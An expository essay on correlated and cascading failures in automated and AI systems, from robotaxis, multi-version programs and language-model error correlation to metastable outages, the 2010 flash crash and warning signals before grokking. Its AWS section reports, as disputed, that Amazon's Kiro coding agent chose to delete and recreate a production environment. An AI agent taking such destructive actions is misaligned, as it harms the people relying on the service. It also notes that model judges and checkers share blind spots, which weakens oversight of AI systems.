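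On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that they had continued despite the earlier restriction and repairs. The order applies only to California and stays in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo nevertheless stopped freeway driving everywhere. It had been offering freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

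In this case Waymo had plenty of warning and acted on it twice before the state did, but it lacked a reliable way to tell whether a repair had worked. Construction zones differ in their signs, cones and layout, so a car can handle the ones that caused earlier incidents and still misread the next one. The public record doesn't show whether the November incidents came from the original defect, a gap in the repair or a new fault.

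The June repair also let remote assistance do more when a car enters a freeway construction zone. That is sensible when one car does so, but seven did on 18 May, and this kind of service had fallen behind in San Francisco five months earlier.

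## How mistakes coincide across models and spread between connected systems

The robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco all belonged to one company and ran the same software. The same was true of those in Wuhan. A hospital or bank can avoid depending on a single system by using models from several suppliers and comparing their answers, but this helps only where the models make different mistakes. Since the 1980s, researchers have repeatedly found that separately built programs fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance, a pattern known as *correlated errors*. Failures can also spread when one system passes a wrong result or an overload to the next, causing systems with no fault of their own to fail too.

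### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers hoped to protect critical software against design faults with *N-version programming*. Several teams each write a program to the same specification without talking to each other, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. The method depended on the versions failing independently.

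Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program took simulated radar readings, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted.

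Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students at different universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also raise the possibility that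 compilers and tests catch one-off mistakes but miss the common ones.

Because their result came from one fairly small program, Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may help less than the theory says, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli of NASA raised a more basic problem in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. No experiment can establish independence at the reliability an airliner needs, because nobody can run three programs for a billion hours to check that they never fail together.

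Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to five coding agents, tools in which a language model writes and tests a program by itself. They varied the underlying model and the programming language to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

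Most of the overlap came from one misunderstanding. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that would contain them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 failed tests for a single program to 131 for a voting group of three. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, and two sound programs easily outvote it. About 68% of the possible groups never failed. The rest failed on about 416 tests on average, close to the maximum of 419, so voting seems to have removed the individual mistakes and left the shared one almost untouched.

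### The effect of a small common share

Reliability engineers have a simple formula for this, the *beta-factor model*. Suppose each of *n* systems fails with probability *p*, and a share *b* of each system's failures comes from a cause that hits all of them. The probability that all fail together is then approximately

bp + ((1 − b)p)^n.

The first term represents failures from a common cause, and the second is the chance that the remaining, independent failures coincide. The results below are for three systems that each fail 1% of the time.

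| Common share *b* | Calculation | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01³ | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001 + 0.0099³ | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 0.001 + 0.009³ | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |

If only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the three systems fail together a thousand times as often as independence predicts. Adding a fourth system would lower the chance of all of them failing together by less than a tenth of a percent. Reducing *p* or *b* helps more. The formula is crude because it assumes that a common cause affects either every system or none, whereas the faults in Knight and Leveson's programs affected two, three or eight of them. It is also hard to apply in practice because it requires knowing *b*, which people have only recently begun to measure for AI systems.

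### Shared data and commercial services

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, gave the name *algorithmic monoculture* to a situation in which many firms rely on the same algorithm for decisions such as hiring. Firms can also use different algorithms that share ingredients, such as training data. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, asked whether shared ingredients make systems fail the same people. They measured this with a ratio,

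H = P(all systems fail the same person) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k),

where the bottom line is the product of the individual error rates. H is 1 if the failures are independent. In the table above, a common share of 10% gives an H of about 1,000.

One experiment used American census records to train three models, which predicted whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. Either all three models learned from the same people's records, or each learned from its own sample from the same source. Across three datasets and four kinds of model, sharing the records generally raised H. Error rates barely changed, so a company that looked only at accuracy would not have noticed. There were exceptions, though, and the results are noisy because there are few cases in which every model fails.

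In another experiment, which used photographs of celebrities, models trained only on those photographs had the most failures in common, and models built on CLIP had fewer. CLIP is a *foundation model* for images, meaning a large general model that companies adapt to many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues had expected models built on a common foundation model to overlap more than models trained from scratch. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the models built on it from picking up the quirks of one photo collection. A shared foundation model is therefore not a reliable sign of shared mistakes, at least in models of this size.

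Mistakes also coincide across commercial products. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three competing services on each of three tasks, from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The data covered 2020 to 2022 and, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), included 1.7 million data points. The table shows four of the eleven datasets. Its third column multiplies the three services' error rates, which gives how often all three would fail together if their errors were independent.

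| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| Emotion in faces (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Opinion in reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

The gap is widest for the most accurate services. On spoken commands, all three failed together about 260 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Across the eleven datasets, all three typically failed together about half as often as the best service failed. In the beta-factor formula, *b* was nearer 50% than 10%.

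Some of these shared failures must come from the inputs, because a mumbled word is hard for any system. Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for difficulty, because what is hard for a machine may be easy for a person. They say they had no trouble labelling the faces on which every service failed. This is limited evidence that the faces were easy, since people often disagree about what emotion a face shows.

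When one service improved, it fixed relatively few of the cases that the other services also got wrong. Amazon's tool for judging reviews corrected 303 of its earlier mistakes between 2020 and 2021, and none was a case that both competitors had also got wrong. On average, cases that both other services had got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes an improving service could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix.

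### Language models that agree on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison of language models' mistakes. They used models' stored answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both had got wrong and measured how often the two had picked the same wrong option. Counting all agreement would have been misleading, because two good models agree whenever both are right.

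| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |

Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often. So did accurate models, even across companies and designs. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them. A customer who bought both as a precaution would have had little more protection than from buying one.

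The chance figures assume that a model picks among the wrong options at random, but neither models nor people do. A good exam question has a tempting wrong answer that attracts both. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, since accurate models would agree on the correct answer and both be marked wrong. This may explain part of the higher agreement among accurate models. When the answer really is wrong, though, the reason for the agreement makes little difference to a user, because a second model will often confirm the mistake.

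The same paper shows how such overlap could affect job applicants. Twenty models rated 60 real résumés, and each firm in a simulated market interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. If twenty firms chose applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the power 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% is an upper limit on the harm.

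Newer measurements mostly concern combining many models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, but the vote did not show which one.

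Chen (2026) argues in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlation between pairs of models is the wrong number to watch. If all the models in a pool are wrong on the same share β of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time, and the pairwise correlations do not determine β. For example, suppose models A, B and C each miss two of four questions, and each pair has exactly one miss in common. There may be one question that all three miss, in which case β is 1/4, or there may be no such question, in which case β is 0.

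| Question | Missed by, first case | Missed by, second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | nobody | C |

Any two of the models fail together equally often in both cases. But in the first case, at least one model gets each question right, while in the second, all three fail on a quarter of the questions.

Chen then tested 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading ones of mid-2026. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 models were wrong, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems (the 95% interval is 3.0% to 8.1%), and a few errors in the answer key would change it considerably. Chen found a similar excess in programming problems, which are graded by running the code, so errors in the answer key are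 less likely to explain the whole effect.

### What a second opinion is worth

These results matter most where companies use one model to check another, as they now do to grade answers, filter training data and watch systems in use. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority counted as correct. To express how much independent information a panel of *k* judges holds, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics,

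n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 independent votes. However many judges of this kind someone adds, the total can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The models were wrong on 9% of the pairs on which all nine agreed. People also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may be defensible, and several of the judges, such as GPT-4o, were no longer new. But Kohli also found between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes on three other sets of questions.

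It would seem to follow that lower correlation means fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why the gain can be small. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each accepts 20% of false claims. At a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 brings this down to 8.2%, but making each model slightly better, so that it accepts 15%, brings it down to 6.8% with no change in the correlation.

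Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 open models to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared mistakes rose slightly.

A mistake shared by two models normally goes unnoticed, because their answers agree and nobody has a reason to check them. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of these mistakes. They put a claim and its opposite to both models separately, for instance that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, each has made a mistake, and this can be seen without knowing the right answer. In the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and contradictions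 of this kind could prove that at least 11% were false. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and these make up a larger share of the models' shared mistakes when the models are more consistent.

### When one failure causes another

The mistakes described so far coincide without any contact between the systems. In a *cascade*, one failure brings about the next. Whether it stays small depends mainly on a single number, *R*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One failure leads on average to R more, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

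1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R).

An R of 0.5 gives two failures in all, 0.8 gives five and 0.95 gives twenty. Above 1 the sum has no limit, and the cascade can grow until there are no more systems it can reach. At an R of 1.2, the tenth round has about six new failures and the thirtieth about 240. Chance also matters, especially at the start, so a cascade with an R above 1 may still stop after one or two rounds.

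Suppose an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and acts in repeated steps, sends a wrong report to four other agents. Each has a 30% chance of acting on the error and passing it on, so each failure causes an average of 1.2 more (R = 1.2). A check that catches a third of the errors lowers R to 0.8, and the expected total is then five failures instead of an open-ended series. But if the checking model has the same blind spots as the agents, it may catch a third of errors in general and almost none of those the agents miss, so R stays close to 1.2. The calculation also treats all systems as alike, when in practice a few, such as a large cloud service, have far more dependants than the rest.

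### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some cascades continue after the event that set them off has ended. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) described this type of breakdown in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. It needs a trigger, such as a brief surge in traffic, and a *sustaining effect*, a feedback loop that keeps the system in its bad state.

The usual loop involves retries. When a program gets no answer within a set time, it sends the request again, which is sensible if the message was lost. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a service that can normally handle 300 requests a second and receives 280. If a short interruption makes those requests time out, the users' programs resend them, and the service now receives 560 a second. It falls further behind, more requests time out, and the retries continue even after the interruption ends.

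With one retry for each request, the service can recover by itself only if the original traffic is below 150 requests a second, because double that traffic is still within its capacity. Between 150 and 300, it works until something disturbs it, and then it stays down. Its response times may not show which side of 150 it is on. Bronson and colleagues therefore call these failures black swans and say that nothing in the past points to them. That is true for an operator who watches only past performance, but one who knows the capacity and the retry rules can calculate the dangerous range in advance, though not when a trigger will occur. Brooker (2021), an engineer who reviewed the paper on his blog, praised it but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering and health care already knew such problems well.

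Huang, Magnusson and colleagues then searched public incident reports for more metastable failures in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, they studied 22 failures from 11 organisations, and retries kept the failure going in more than half. At least four of fifteen major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade were metastable failures. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls such failures rare overall but surprisingly common among the outages that make the news. They are not specific to AI, but a language-model service receives much of its traffic from other programs, and an agent that repeats a step when it gets no answer adds to the load just as an ordinary retry does.

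### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented cascade among automated decision-making systems took place in the American stock market. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed it in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The trading programs followed rules that people had written and were not AI in the modern sense.

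Share prices had already fallen that day over worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a large fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They do not like to hold large positions, so they soon began reselling the contracts, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This repeated reselling raised the trading volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster.

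The loop fits the branching rule. If each contract the program sold led to *k* further trades within the next minute, the added volume would let the program sell 0.09 × (1 + k) more contracts, which exceeds 1 once k passes about ten. The real market also had other buyers and sellers, so this calculation only illustrates how heavy trading among the intermediaries could keep the selling going.

The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved abnormally, in case the data were wrong. As with robotaxis that stop when unsure, pausing was prudent for each firm but harmful when many did it at once, because few buyers remained. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The main indexes fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast after a five-second trading halt interrupted the selling of futures. The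 exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before.

It is less clear who started the events than in what order they happened. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, over large sham orders placed that day, which they said had contributed to the imbalance. The spread from one automated system to the next does not depend on who started it.

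### Warnings about AI agents and finance

Most of the evidence on modern AI in finance consists of warnings. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk, and that trading systems built on similar models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. The first problem would have a common cause, and the second would combine a common cause with a cascade, as in 2010. The reasoning is sound, but the committee was describing what could happen. The simulated job market of Kim and colleagues likewise demonstrates a mechanism, and no real applicants were rejected in it.

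The correlations measured between language models don't directly apply to markets. They come from questions with one right answer, whereas traders who consult the same model can still differ in their aims, their data and how long they plan to hold an investment. But two trading programs can cause trouble without making the same mistake if they sell at the same moment, whether their reasons are good or bad.

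*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sets out how failures could arise when AI agents interact. It sorts systems by who can step in. One organisation may run all the agents, several may work under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. A company that runs all the agents can stop everything if it sees an error spreading. In the other two cases, it can switch off only its own agents, and the error may already have reached a supplier or customer.

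This is a framework for thinking about risk, and its list of open problems includes gaps in the evidence on how such failures occur. One of its observations bears on how large *R* is likely to be. Agents work best at writing software, because a program can be run and errors show up quickly. In law, only a qualified person can tell whether the work is right, and in long plans early errors build up over later steps. If this is right, errors should travel furthest in work that is slow and expensive to check.

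### The disputed Amazon interruption of December 2025

One widely reported incident sounds like an observed case. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, was down for 13 hours in one region. According to Amazon employees cited in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that the employees also said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineer had not needed a colleague's approval, which is normally required.

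Amazon rejects the conclusion and blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The statement says the interruption affected a single service in one of Amazon's 39 regions. The company says that Kiro asks for permission before it acts unless someone changes the setting, and that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

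The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon calls the AI tool's involvement a coincidence, but that still concedes the tool was involved. Excessive permissions explain why the tool could delete a working environment, but not why it did so, and an experienced engineer with the same permissions might well have avoided it. Without Kiro's logs, outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says Amazon has since added "numerous safeguards", which fits the company's own diagnosis at least in part.

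The public accounts describe one agent damaging one service in one place, and they mention no other system that failed as a result. The employees described a second incident involving an AI tool, but Amazon says it did not affect any service that customers use. Two months earlier, in October 2025, a much larger failure had spread from Amazon's cloud. That 15-hour outage, which the company attributed to a bug in its automation software, took many customers' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT.

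## Why some abrupt failures have no measurable precursor

A memory leak can give hours of warning before a program crashes, but CrowdStrike's rule file crashed computers with no build-up. Ecologists and climate scientists deal with the same difference when they ask whether a fish stock or an ocean current shows signs of trouble before it collapses. Their theory of *early-warning signals* explains when such signs should appear and why many technical faults produce none.

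### Slower recovery before a tipping point

A stable system returns to its normal state after a small disturbance, as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. If the bowl slowly becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to return. Eventually the bowl is gone, and the ball rolls away and settles elsewhere. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues call the slower recovery *critical slowing down* in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), and describe possible signs of it in past climates, fish stocks and the human brain. Minutes before an epileptic seizure, for example, the brain's electrical signal may start to vary more.

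The simplest model needs one equation. Let x(t) be the distance of the system from its normal state at time *t*. Then

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + s · e(t),

where *a*, between 0 and 1, is the share of a deviation that remains one step later, e(t) is a random disturbance with mean 0 and variance 1, and *s* sets the size of the disturbances. New disturbances are independent of old deviations, so their variances add up. The variance at the next step is a² times the present variance, plus s². Once the variance V has settled, it is the same at both steps, so V = a²V + s², which gives

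V = s² / (1 − a²).

The *autocorrelation*, the correlation between one value and the next, equals *a*. Near a tipping point, *a* approaches 1, and both quantities rise even though the disturbances are no larger.

| a (autocorrelation) | Variance | Steps until half of a disturbance is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 s² | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 s² | 7 |
| 0.99 | 50 s² | 69 |

More realistic models behave similarly. Scheffer and colleagues simulated a harvested population and raised the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6, close to the point of collapse. The standard deviation of the population rose from 0.016 to 0.091, and its autocorrelation from 0.76 to 0.90.

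Computer services can also recover more slowly as they near capacity. Suppose a server handles 300 requests a second and a short burst leaves 60 requests waiting. If 200 new requests arrive each second, the server can also process 100 waiting requests a second, so it clears the backlog in 0.6 seconds. At 290 new requests a second it takes 6 seconds, and at 299 it takes a minute. An operator could measure this slower recovery long before the queue grows without limit. The same would apply to Waymo's queue for remote help if requests rose slowly.

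Even then, the signal can be hard to see. The typical error in an estimate of *a* from *n* observations is about √((1 − a²)/n). With 100 observations and an *a* of 0.9, that is 0.04, so a rise to 0.95 could easily be chance. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with many interacting parts, the usual indicators may emerge only very close to the tipping point. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), autocorrelation works as a warning only if the measured quantity strongly reflects the part of the system that is losing stability. A server's response time may reflect an overloaded queue, but it does not indicate how accurate a model's answers are.

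### Jumps without any slowing down

The theory assumes that something weakens the system gradually. Scheffer and colleagues point out that there is no signal when outside conditions change quickly and permanently, or when a rare extreme event strikes a system whose stability has not changed. Many of the worst technical faults fit one of these descriptions. In Cloudflare's outage of November 2025, a change in database permissions led to an oversized file that crashed the company's proxies. The proxies were as stable as ever until the file arrived, so no statistic of that morning's traffic could have shown that they were about to crash.

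A latent fault that only a rare input can trigger gives no warning either. Suppose one request in ten million triggers it. The chance that the next request will do so is one in ten million, whether the service has run correctly for a day or a year. Past performance may help an engineer estimate how rare the trigger is, but not predict when it will come. The top-k bug in Claude's serving software was this kind of fault, because it took effect only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

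A system can also jump to a new state by chance. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, simulated a ball pushed by random kicks around a landscape with two valleys. In one simulation, they slowly changed the landscape until the ball's valley disappeared, and both the variance and autocorrelation of its position rose before it moved to the other valley. In the other simulation, the landscape stayed the same and the kicks were stronger. The kicks eventually threw the ball over the hill between the valleys, and neither measure rose beforehand.

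Jumps of the second kind are very sensitive to the strength of the noise. A standard approximation from physics gives the average wait as

T ≈ C · exp(2h / σ²),

where *h* is the height of the hill, σ is the strength of the kicks and C depends on the shape of the landscape. In Ditlevsen and Johnsen's landscape, *h* is 0.25 and C is about 4.4. With σ at 0.20 the average wait is about 1.2 million time units, and with σ at 0.25 it is about 13,000. A quarter more noise therefore makes jumps about ninety times as frequent, but the ball returns from a small push as quickly as before, so the autocorrelation does not change.

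Ditlevsen and Johnsen then looked for both signals in a Greenland ice core, which records a series of abrupt warmings during the last glacial period. They found no significant rise in variance and autocorrelation before any of the warmings. They concluded that chance fluctuations caused these jumps and that predicting future ones might be wishful thinking.

They therefore disagreed with Scheffer and colleagues, who had cited a rise in autocorrelation before eight other abrupt climate changes as evidence of slowing down. Ditlevsen and Johnsen object that a rise in only one of the two measures does not prove slowing down, because a weakening system should show both. The formula supports this objection, at least for variance. If the disturbances double in size while *a* stays at 0.5, the variance becomes 5.3 s², the same as if *a* had risen to 0.9 and the disturbances had not changed. An operator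 who plotted only the variance of a service's load could mistake larger fluctuations in traffic for a sign that the service was close to collapse.

Finally, conditions may change too fast for the system to keep up. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) calls this rate-dependent tipping and distinguishes it from tipping caused by lost stability or by noise. In the paper's simplest model, the system closes a fixed share *k* of the gap to its moving target per unit of time. If the target moves at a steady speed *r*, the gap settles at *r/k*, and the system tips if the gap exceeds some limit.

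Suppose a company adds servers automatically, closing 10% of its shortfall every minute. Its service fails when it is 50 servers short. If demand grows by four servers a minute, the shortfall settles at 40 and the service survives. If demand grows by six, the shortfall rises toward 60 and passes 50 in less than twenty minutes. The same final demand might be harmless if it arrived more slowly. Because the recovery rate stays at 10% a minute, recovery doesn't slow down and the usual indicators stay flat. But the growing shortfall is a precursor, so an operator who tracks it directly can still act.

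### False signals in records that end in collapse

People often test a warning signal on past disasters, which can make a worthless signal look good. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) demonstrated this in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* with simulated animal populations in a constant environment. Births and deaths were random, and a population that fell below a certain size usually died out. The populations were not approaching a tipping point, but 266 of them collapsed by chance. Boettiger and Hastings cut off each of these records just before the collapse and looked for rising variance and autocorrelation. Many of the records showed a stronger upward trend than those of identical populations that survived.

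A population that dies out by chance must first go through a run of declines. During such a run, each value resembles the last and lies far from the average, so autocorrelation and variance both rise. Populations with the same fluctuations usually recovered, so these increases were not successful warnings. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that any large chance fluctuation can produce the pattern, whether or not a collapse follows.

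The fallacy in the paper's title comes from a Californian trial. A mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. But several people among millions may match, and all but one of them are innocent. California's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. Similarly, even if a signal precedes most collapses, a collapse may still be unlikely when the signal appears. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a study of honey bee colonies, therefore treats warning as a classification problem. It tests whether the signal separates colonies that later collapse from those that survive, and finds that the signal gives no actionable warning.

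An engineer who searches the logs after an outage runs the same risk. The hours before an outage usually contain something odd, and only the logs of ordinary days can show whether it means anything. Boettiger and Hastings say repeated experiments are the best protection because they include the cases in which nothing happened. They also fitted a more specific statistical model, of a system approaching a tipping point, to the same 266 records. It gave no false signals, though they warn that the method could still produce them.

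### Hidden progress before grokking

Neural network training is a good place to look for precursors because researchers can repeat it as often as they like. The best-known abrupt change in training, *grokking*, is an improvement. The network first memorises its training examples and scores badly on new ones, then thousands of steps later its accuracy on new examples rises sharply. The training loss has long been low by then and provides no warning of the change.

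Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the network had been changing throughout training. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarises their work. The task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 9 + 5 gives 2 on a twelve-hour dial. Nanda and colleagues took the network apart and found that it turned each number into waves and added the numbers using a trigonometric identity. Over three phases of training, the network memorised the examples, then built the wave mechanism, then removed what was no longer needed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the mechanism's components can be tracked before accuracy jumps. Researchers call a quantity that reveals such hidden learning a *progress measure*.

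This one requires knowing which mechanism the network will learn. Truong and colleagues looked for a more general measure in the network's internal activity. They took the directions in which this activity varies, let p_k be the share of the total variance in direction *k*, and computed

H = −Σ p_k log p_k / log d,

where *d* is the number of directions. H is 1 if the activity varies equally in all directions and 0 if it varies in only one. In all ten of their runs, H fell below about 0.61 before the network grokked, on average 1,020 steps before. When they interfered with the network to prevent the fall, grokking came about 5,000 steps later.

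As an alarm, H would have been wrong every time in a simpler type of network, where it fell in the same way but grokking never followed. Truong and colleagues could forecast grokking 12,370 steps ahead on average, but the timing was imprecise, with a 95% range of 6,000 steps in either direction.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, used a measure that needs no knowledge of the mechanism. It compares the weights after training on batch A then batch B with the weights after training on them in reverse order. A large difference means the loss landscape around the weights is strongly curved. On a task that translates simple commands into actions, the measure rose before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. In the slowest run, it rose at step 3,000 and grokking came at step 115,000.

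A warning this early gives little idea of when the change will come. Xu fitted a formula relating the lead time to the total time until grokking, but nobody knows the total time in advance. For a slow run, the formula also gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, which is longer than the run took to grok.

False alarms are a more serious problem. Xu's rule requires a tenfold rise in the measure and a minimum value, but the measure grew 30- to 50-fold even in arithmetic runs that never grokked. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) acknowledges that the measure's size can be used only in retrospect to distinguish these runs from those that grokked.

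Some researchers doubt that grokking always has a gradual cause. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a chance escape from a valley, like the jumps in Ditlevsen and Johnsen's second simulation. In its minimal model, the waiting time grows exponentially with the ratio of the batch size to the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step). If this is right, researchers could calculate the average wait but not predict when grokking will happen in a particular run. The studies of hidden progress are hard to reconcile with pure chance, at least for the small transformers they examined.

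### Jumps created by the metric

An apparent jump may also come from how people score a model. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument about *emergent abilities*, skills that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew larger. Many of these skills had all-or-nothing scores. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As *p* climbs steadily from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%, which looks like a sudden jump to someone who counts only whole answers.

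A small drop in accuracy per digit can sharply lower the share of fully correct answers, just as a small gain can sharply raise it. A smoother score would show the decline earlier and could provide a warning. Similarly, a cut-off in the scoring can make gradual misbehaviour after flawed training look sudden.

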